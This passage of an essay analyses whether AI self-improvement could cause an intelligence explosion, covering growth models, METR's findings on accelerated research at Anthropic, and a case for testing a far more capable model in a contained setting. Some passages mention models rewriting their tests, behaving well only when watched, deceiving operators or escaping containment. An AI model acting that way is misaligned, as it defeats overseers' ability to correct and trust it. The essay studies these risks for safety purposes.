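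Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Counting it as part of past research effort lowers the central efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8. The model treats AI with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient labour, an omission that works in the opposite direction. The 49% is therefore mostly a sign that the available data cannot settle whether the loop would sustain itself.

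### Accelerating growth need not become infinite

In both models so far, growth that keeps accelerating also becomes infinite at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) shows that this results from the choice of equation. For example, if S rises at a rate of S × log S, growth accelerates forever but S is finite at every date. The same is true if an AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on.

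Growth can become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into the time before that date. Whether they fit depends on the generation time, which is the time from one AI to the better AI it helps build. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. After each doubling, the AIs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long, and speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

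Real generation times probably have a minimum. Designing a better pretraining method takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips may take decades. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains will likely run out quickly unless the model itself also improves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore predicts growth that accelerates while AI shortens the loop, then becomes a very fast exponential, and then levels off.

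A minimum time to build each generation wouldn't necessarily make growth manageable. In the first row of the table above, doublings start to take less than a month after about 18 months. If each generation takes at least a month and is twice as good as the last, growth from then on is a steady exponential of about 4,000-fold a year.

Near the border, growth curves that look very similar early on can have completely different futures. If one loop has λ−β at 0.05 and another has it at −0.05, and both take six months to double the first time, the third doubling takes 5.6 months in the first loop and 6.4 months in the second. Measurements of AI are far too noisy to reliably tell these apart, yet the first curve becomes infinite within 15 years and the second never does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that no finite run of data can prove that growth is heading for infinity, because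 that depends on the whole future course of the curve.

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly steadily in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, argues that machine design will very plausibly show the diminishing returns seen in chess, and that this casts real doubt on Good's intelligence explosion. That argument is weaker because the pattern in chess depends on the choice of scale, but the general point about diminishing returns stands.

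METR's time horizon could become infinite just because a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it lacked other abilities. This is a reason for caution about Tadepalli's high capability return, which relies on the horizon.

### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is the best-known recent sceptic of an intelligence explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) expects very rapid progress but estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) summarises Naam’s reasons: AI can automate only short chunks of research, returns are diminishing, faster progress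 needs exponentially more money and compute, and there was no sign yet of acceleration.

Diminishing returns and rising costs are weaker evidence against an explosion than they appear. The standard model already assumes that ideas get harder to find. Whenever β is above zero, human researchers need exponentially growing effort to maintain steady growth, so spending would have risen this way whether λ/β were 0.5 or 2. The more useful evidence is how fast software has improved relative to the effort put into it. Smith also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That finding is also compatible with an explosion unless β is larger than λ.

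Naam's point about short chunks of research is right about the present, but we can infer little from it about a loop in which AI does all the research. Suppose people and AI can replace one another, and AI does a tenth of the research. A 1% improvement in AI then raises research effort by only 0.1%, so the loop is a tenth as strong as it would be under full automation. If λ equals β, the loop is ten times too weak to sustain itself today but will just sustain itself once AI does all the research. We would therefore expect to measure about Naam's factor of five to ten now even if the fully automated loop were close to the threshold.

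If he meant his estimate for fully automated research, it is much more pessimistic. It implies a λ/β of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, which is far below most published estimates but close to what Tadepalli's lowest figure for efficiency progress would give.

A feedback loop in which AI does little of the work would produce little visible acceleration, so the apparent lack of acceleration in September 2026 was not strong evidence against such a loop. It is now doubtful that acceleration was absent. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

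Naam has a better objection in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), where he doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. In the model, this is a claim that λ is low. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. If λ is 0.3, they make progress only about 63 times as fast. A lower λ is also less likely to exceed β.

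AI researchers can also work faster instead of in greater numbers, which avoids much of the duplication. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that AIs already work at about ten times human speed. Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from hopeless to better than the best people within a few years because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. Checking a proof takes little compute, but checking a new training method may require training a model, so the comparison with mathematics is weakest for the research that a compute shortage would affect most.

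The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck for another reason. He argues that any work people understand well enough to specify as a task can be handed to AI, but that the work between tasks is hard to formalise and still essential. If that work makes up 5% of research and AI can never do it, research output could still rise about 2,000-fold under Tadepalli's central assumptions before people became an absolute limit. The limit is 20-fold if no amount of other work can make up for a missing task. Narayanan may therefore be right that there will be no explosion in the strict sense, even if progress becomes many times faster.

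### Would a strong loop be a hard takeoff?

A loop that meets the mathematical definition of an explosion can still be fairly slow. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1, so an efficiency return of 1.07 means that λ−β is at most about 0.065. If the first doubling takes six months, each later one takes at least 95% as long as the one before it. A thousandfold improvement then takes about four years, compared with five without acceleration, which would give people time to learn from many intermediate systems.

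A feedback loop in which growth slows can be more abrupt than one in which it accelerates. Suppose λ−β is −0.5, so that each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, but the first takes only a week. Software improves 32-fold in under three months and a thousandfold in about 17 months, sooner than in the explosive case in the table, which started with a six-month doubling. For safety, the pace when AI takes over research may matter more than whether growth accelerates afterwards.

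Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this starting pace could be very high. It says that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If research effort rises a thousandfold and λ is 0.5, progress becomes about 32 times as fast, unless experiments hold it back.

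Whether AI progress speeds up suddenly depends on how AI takes over the last research tasks. Christiano's view fits a loop in which AI's share of the work rises steadily, so that progress speeds up over several years. But the last few tasks have a disproportionate effect. In Tadepalli's model, when AI's share of tasks rises from 90% to 99%, the ceiling on research output rises from about 370 times the human level to more than 130,000 times. If companies already had huge numbers of AI researchers held up by the few tasks that still required humans, a modest gain in capability could remove that bottleneck for all of them at once, resulting in a hard takeoff.

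A hard takeoff would probably still take longer than the hours Yudkowsky once thought possible. Lermen points out in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that in 2008 Yudkowsky was describing an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Today's models have no special insight into their own workings, so companies use them for research on the next model instead. A person or an AI has to train and test that model before it can contribute to the research. As long as training takes weeks or months, a takeoff could plausibly happen within a year, but probably not in a single afternoon.

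## Evidence on whether AI capability jumps or accelerates

The clearest evidence of a jump in capability would come from a series of models that differ only in size or training compute. In a scaling experiment, researchers train models of many sizes with the same recipe and measure how each skill changes along the series. Commercial products make poor comparisons because a new one usually has more compute, different training text, more reinforcement learning and better tools than the last, and outsiders can rarely tell which of these made the difference.

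### Skills that seem to appear from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected results of this kind, in which larger models had skills that smaller ones lacked. On simple arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion weights, when scores rose sharply. On an exam covering dozens of subjects, models of up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did far better. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent because extending the curve for small models would not have predicted them. If dangerous skills behave like this, a company could test a model for hacking ability, find none, and wrongly conclude that the next size up would have none either.

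Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of scoring rule creates many of these jumps. If a ten-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the improvement became smooth. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

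Scoring with partial credit shows whether a skill is growing, which helps with forecasting, but it is less reassuring about safety because real tasks often give no partial credit. A break-in that needs ten correct steps fails if the attacker gets only nine right, so a smooth rise in reliability at each step can still produce a sudden rise in successful break-ins. Researchers can anticipate that rise by measuring reliability at each step, if they know which steps to measure and how reliable a model must be at each one.

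According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final pretraining loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Other skills were harder to forecast. For example, larger models had been getting worse at a test of whether they judge a past bet by the odds at the time or by how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

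Loss is easier to forecast than skills, so researchers have tried to predict skills from loss. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same text. Models with equal loss did about equally well on tests, whatever their size. On some tests, scores were no better than guessing until loss fell below a certain value, even with scoring rules that gave partial credit, so the scoring rule doesn't explain every threshold. Beyond these thresholds, scores rose gradually as loss fell, which is much less alarming than a sudden jump to mastery.

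Loss may predict skills less precisely than those experiments suggest. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites evidence that models do better on test questions whose wording is common in ordinary text. A good score may therefore partly reflect how closely the test resembles the model's training text.

Later training is a bigger complication. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the skill of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the index rose over time at 52% of the pace set by the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss.

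### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Developers can measure their own unreleased models, and METR has had unusually long access to one company's figures. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

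METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent rate is about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

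The interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's main analysis. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference could be because Anthropic's older models were better than their recorded scores, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

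METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to hold back confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public AECI figures give some support for the acceleration itself, but the 80% figure is an informed opinion whose basis outsiders can't see.

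In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

AI progress had already sped up once, before AI could have been much help to researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted later models, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning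 models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from a test in which models have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The three that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI therefore warned that the acceleration might be narrower than it looked. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the two lines, so the data are not enough to determine the exact form of the growth.

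This earlier speed-up suggests another explanation for what METR found. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second, separate speed-up, one might expect the best models overall to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once. Anthropic may have got its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

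The explanation fits METR's lower estimate for all developers together, but it fits some of Anthropic's own history less well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same pretraining loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so Anthropic was already getting large gains from training after pretraining eight months before METR's break. Anthropic could still have scaled up that training much further in late 2025, and METR thinks non-AI factors mattered then. METR's claim about AI is mostly about why progress has stayed fast since.

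The acceleration may also be temporary. Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, argues that companies are expanding methods that are expensive to scale but started from very low levels. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold a year relative to it, the two are equal after two years, and further growth at that rate would soon take up the whole budget. Popst adds that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers.

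One year of faster progress is compatible with both explanations, but they lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic is going through the same kind of speed-up that OpenAI had earlier, its progress should continue in a roughly straight line at the new rate, or slow down when the company can no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper.

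### From doubled progress to tenfold research labour

If AI is the main cause, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, which grows through both extra training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes a factor of 4 a year, for a total of 16. To make two years' progress in one, a company needs a factor of 256. Extra training compute still contributes only 4, so algorithms must contribute 64, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old pace. If algorithms already accounted for more than half of the growth, the necessary speed-up is smaller. Cotra estimates it at about 2.5 to 3, and widens this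 to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI hasn't given them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and can partly replace each other. In the growth model described earlier, this means σ is 1 and research effort is proportional to the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

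Ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra thinks the necessary factor might be about ten after several months at the new pace. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

The tenfold figure is very sensitive to its inputs. If training compute and algorithms contribute equally, the first two steps give a labour factor of only 2.6 when overall progress is 1.3 times as fast (the low end of what METR considers plausible) and 25 when it is 3 times as fast. The result also depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, labour needs to rise about 4-fold with a weight of 0.7 and about 21-fold with a weight of 0.3.

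Anthropic's staff say informally that they get about a twelvefold boost from internal models, which Cotra thinks fits her estimate surprisingly well. This is weak support, since people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

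Even the low estimate, a factor of 2.6, would be a big change in how AI research works. If the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation that Cotra herself calls naive reaches superintelligence within a year. It assumes the feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress, which the doubling alone doesn't show.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, because AI is further along than he thought and improving faster. He separates this from the question of whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, which depends on a three-stage loop.

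In the first stage, more capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to believe, because Anthropic seems to have gained a great deal of labour from only about two years of progress on the index.

The second stage is from research labour to total research effort, which a shortage of compute for experiments could limit. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that limited compute will cap the pace of progress at several times today's. Nor does it rule out that much algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted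 the analysis of several bottlenecks. Davidson only slightly raises his estimate of this stage.

In the last stage, research effort produces further capability. If non-AI factors made progress easier in late 2025, each unit of effort yielded more than he expected, so he raises his estimate for this stage a bit too.

Davidson's argument holds even if METR is wrong about the cause. If progress has become faster, at least one stage must be stronger than it seemed, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. Someone who doubts that AI supplied the labour should conclude that research effort is more productive than it seemed. Davidson still thinks an intelligence explosion could "go either way", and he knows least about the stage that could stop it, according to the growth model.

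### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The figures Pachocki published in November show a more striking change. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's loss data, leaving out one unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

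Loss would take nearly two years to fall from 0.80 to 0.76 at the old rate, but takes about three months at the new one. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, which loss would reach another five or six months later at the new rate.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pretraining can still produce gains, which is hard to dispute. It is less clear that anything unusual happened in 2026, because the years before may have been unusually slow.

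OpenAI already had a better base model than the ones behind its main products. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a loss of about 0.876. The reasoning model o3 came out two months later with a loss of about 0.902, hardly better than GPT-4's 0.91. Part of the drop in 2026 may therefore come from OpenAI belatedly putting larger, more expensive base models into general use. If its pretraining methods also had a problem during those years, fixing it would have produced a burst of progress.

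A rough check is to ignore the weaker models in between and start from GPT-4.5. OpenAI had reached a loss of 0.76 by late November 2026, so loss fell by an average of at least 0.067 a year from February 2025. That is still three times the old rate. Delayed scale-up could explain a good part of the sevenfold change, but probably not all of it.

Anthropic's loss curve provides another check. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company uses its own code as the test text, so the loss values aren't comparable, though the slopes may be. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

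That is what one would expect if OpenAI was partly catching up. But repairs at OpenAI alone would not explain why Anthropic's curve bent in the same year. Something that affected both companies probably contributed. It could be AI's help with research, or simply better chips reaching both at about the same time.

### When loss and test scores disagree

Neither Epoch's index nor the METR Capability Index has a break at the corresponding time, although one would expect both to turn upwards if OpenAI's base models had improved so much faster. Kaplan's main explanation is that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, and the figures oaoage lists for four OpenAI models show how much that matters.

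| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below both reasoning models. Developers can also change the measured loss by changing the mix of training text or the test format, so a lower loss on company code doesn't necessarily mean an equal gain elsewhere.

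In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested why the loss data have a break and the indices don't. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, for example by reasoning for longer. Progress in using tokens well can raise test scores while loss stays about the same, and the balance between this and better pretraining has changed over time at OpenAI.

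Suppose a company's capability index rises by 15 points every year. In the first year, 12 points come from better use of tokens and 3 from a better base model. In the second year, the split is reversed. Loss might fall four times as fast in the second year, but overall capability would improve at the same pace.

The METR researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than METR's main reports. If they are right, most of what looks dramatic in OpenAI's curve reflects a shift in the source of progress. That could still be a sign of acceleration to come, because developers may need time to learn how best to apply reinforcement learning to much better base models.

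The company data therefore don't consistently show a clear acceleration. Anthropic's index sped up a lot but its loss only a little, while OpenAI's loss sped up enormously with no matching break in the indices. The two sets of findings support each other less than they first seem to, and the case for an AI-driven speed-up still depends mainly on what METR saw at Anthropic.

Unreleased models account for some of the disagreement. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump with no change in the rate of progress, but its internal models rule that out. Tests are also becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. An index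 can fail to show an acceleration if the best models already solve nearly all of its tasks.

### How forecasters reacted

METR's findings surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Cotra thinks it already has.

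Mowshowitz barely changed his mind. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, and people at the leading companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

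Such extrapolations depend on scores from tidy tests, which Naam (2026) thinks differ from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. Estimates of the length of task that a model can finish with 80% reliability, derived from Epoch's index, were 33 times the length OpenAI observed and 41 times the length Google observed. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, were more than 100 times too long.

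A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-world task lengths doubled every 131 days, the pace Tadepalli used for METR's tests, AI in real work would be a little under two years behind the extrapolations. That would delay a takeoff without slowing it. Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but a feedback loop would depend on AI doing these tasks, so continued slow growth would seriously undermine predictions of an explosion in 2027.

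### Why this is not yet evidence of a step

AI progress has probably accelerated, first with reasoning models in 2024 and then, at least at Anthropic, from late 2025. It is less certain that AI caused the second acceleration. Neither finding settles whether capability will jump, because progress can speed up without jumping.

The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate so far for a jump in AI capability. On Epoch AI's index, the top score among non-reasoning models rose from 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 135.8 for a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. OpenAI released o1 about seven months after GPT-4o, and it scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. At the non-reasoning models' rate, that gain would have taken about 1.6 years, so o1 was roughly one year ahead of the trend. This was a real step, but people could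 learn from it, and competitors had their own reasoning models within months.

Anthropic's recent models may include a smaller jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus line, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. METR's analysis rules out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a change of pace. Two unreleased models on the graph seem to be alternative checkpoints of released Anthropic models. Each scores within 1.7 points of its public counterpart, a difference of at most about three weeks of progress at the current rate.

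OpenAI's loss data can't settle the question either. It covers thirteen models over four years, with wide gaps between them, and only a few come after February 2026. A fit made of two connected lines turns any sudden drop into a steep slope, so it cannot distinguish a step from a few months of very fast improvement.

AI's breakthrough in mathematics is harder to reconcile with gradual growth. Loss fell quickly but without any obvious break, yet groundbreaking proofs began to appear at a particular point in that decline. All-or-nothing scoring may explain this, because a proof with a hundred steps fails if any one of them is wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes such a proof in 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so in 90%. Mathematicians experienced something close to a jump, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.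 Models could begin to succeed at hacking, or at deceiving their operators, in the same way.

Christiano's argument that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it fits the events of 2026 well. A moderately strong self-improvement loop would produce roughly a doubling of the pace. But Yudkowsky also expected precursors, and the threshold he worries about lies beyond any model that METR examined, so more points on the same public graphs will not reveal much about it. Closely spaced checkpoints from a single large training run would be more informative, particularly if researchers measured how much each one contributes to AI research.

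## The case for building a far more capable model in a secure setting first

A company could get such checkpoints from a secure test of a model well beyond any in use. The case for running one has five premises:

1. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in models above a certain capability.
2. In a hard takeoff, ordinary releases will not reveal that behaviour in time.
3. A secure setting can hold a model above that level for long enough to study it.
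4. The company, and preferably others too, will act on what the researchers learn.
5. If nobody runs the test, somebody will reach the same level anyway and take less care.

The conclusion depends on all five, and some failures would be much worse than others. The company would waste a lot of money if it ignored the results, but if the model escaped, the test would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

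### Earlier versions of the argument

*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a forum post from 2014, already contains most of this argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The post describes a scenario in which governments in 2040 fund a crash programme to build a superhuman AI in three years, too little time for anyone to prove the design safe. It predicts that the first AGIs will be slow, fragile prototypes, too weak for runaway self-improvement, and so more like the Chicago Pile, the experimental reactor of 1942, than the first atomic bomb.

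Researchers would then have several years to study these systems in isolation. They would strictly limit the AI's data and hardware, and a failsafe would freeze it if its code changed too much too quickly. They could set traps for a malicious AI, try to read its thoughts, and test whether its built-in constraints survived when it modified itself.

One reader agreed that experiments were probably the only way to make real progress, because "provably safe" designs usually turn out to have flaws once someone builds them. Another pointed out that engineers make systems safer in large part by leaving out dangerous components. For example, a nuclear power station can't explode like a bomb because it lacks the necessary parts, not because it has extra controls. If AI is similar, a secure test might be most valuable for finding out which abilities a useful model can do without.

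A later forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, compares AI research to virology, where researchers sometimes give a virus new abilities to learn how to defend against it. The post asks whether AI researchers should do the same with abilities that no sane person would want an AI to have, such as knowing whether it is in real use. Without such experiments, it is hard to see how anyone could check that a detector for these abilities works. The post also raises possible precautions, such as experimenting only in very simple artificial worlds and keeping the code offline so that future models don't train on it.

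Planting one dangerous ability in a weak model is much safer than making a model stronger in every way, and it may be enough to test a detector. But researchers can only plant abilities they have already thought of. They might discover others by studying a far more capable model.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, a leading AI company, used a version of the argument to explain why it existed. It gave four reasons for doing safety research on the strongest models. The most serious problems might arise only near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as having two models debate each other so that a person can judge which is right. Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic admitted that this creates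 a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

### Would weaker models show the danger?

Some kinds of misbehaviour clearly require a minimum level of ability. For example, a model must be able to tell whether its operators are watching before it can behave well only when they are. Yudkowsky argues that an AI won't turn against its operators until it can reliably hide what it is doing, which also implies such a threshold.

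Weaker models may show the same faults as stronger ones in milder forms. A programming model that rewrites its tests is already cheating, and researchers can study that in a model they can easily control, so there is good reason not to build a stronger model just to study cheating. This argument is less convincing for strategies that humans don't understand, which Anthropic lists among the problems that might arise only with very advanced AI.

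Even if a behaviour appears only above a threshold, ordinary releases might reveal it soon enough to correct it. Suppose researchers need a year to understand and correct a fault, and a new model comes out every four months. Three more models will be in use before the correction is ready. If each is only slightly stronger than the last, the fault will probably not have grown much, but if one is far stronger, the correction will come too late. Training that model a year before deploying it would give the researchers the time they need.

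No development so far, not even the arrival of reasoning models, has required this much advance warning. But that record offers only limited reassurance, because Anthropic warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. If growth stays gradual, a secure test will add considerable cost and mostly show what the next few releases would have shown anyway.

### Could a secure setting hold the model?

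A company has far more control over a model in a laboratory than over one that customers are using. It can cut the model off from outside networks, limit who talks to it, record everything it does and shut it down without disrupting anyone's service. These measures should work well on a model that is only somewhat better than people at hacking and persuasion.

However, the 2014 post's argument that containment will work depends on the first AGIs staying weak for years, which is close to assuming gradual growth. If a hard takeoff is likely, the test is more useful, but the model is also more likely to become too capable to contain partway through training. Containment is therefore the hardest premise to defend when the planned jump in capability is very large.

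The secure setting also has to keep people out. A spy who stole the weights would have a model years ahead of the public ones and could use it without testing it. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it needs to "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in several areas, including protecting its models from theft and sabotage. An unreleased model is also unsafe if it can reach insecure systems, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

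### Would the results make any difference?

A demonstration is usually more persuasive than a forecast. If a model in a laboratory repeatedly tried to deceive its operators, executives and governments would find it much harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if safety turned out to be practically unsolvable, its role would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm".

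But a company that has just spent a fortune training the best model in the world will badly want to use it. The 2014 post predicts that people will want to put the AIs to work as soon as the controlled experiments have gone well, but it suggests little about what to do then. The company may also keep much of what it learns secret, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. The premise would be more believable if the company announced before training which results would stop it from using the model, and let outsiders check the results.

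The last premise, that someone less careful would get there anyway, depends on how close the competition is. *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety would involve, says safety work depends largely on access to the latest technology, so a careful company that falls behind loses much of its influence. A company with a lead of several years couldn't use this argument, because it could wait without falling behind. Companies may also create the rivals they worry about. A critic in the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* thought OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up progress by racing each other, although both presented themselves as safety-minded.

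### How the test would work

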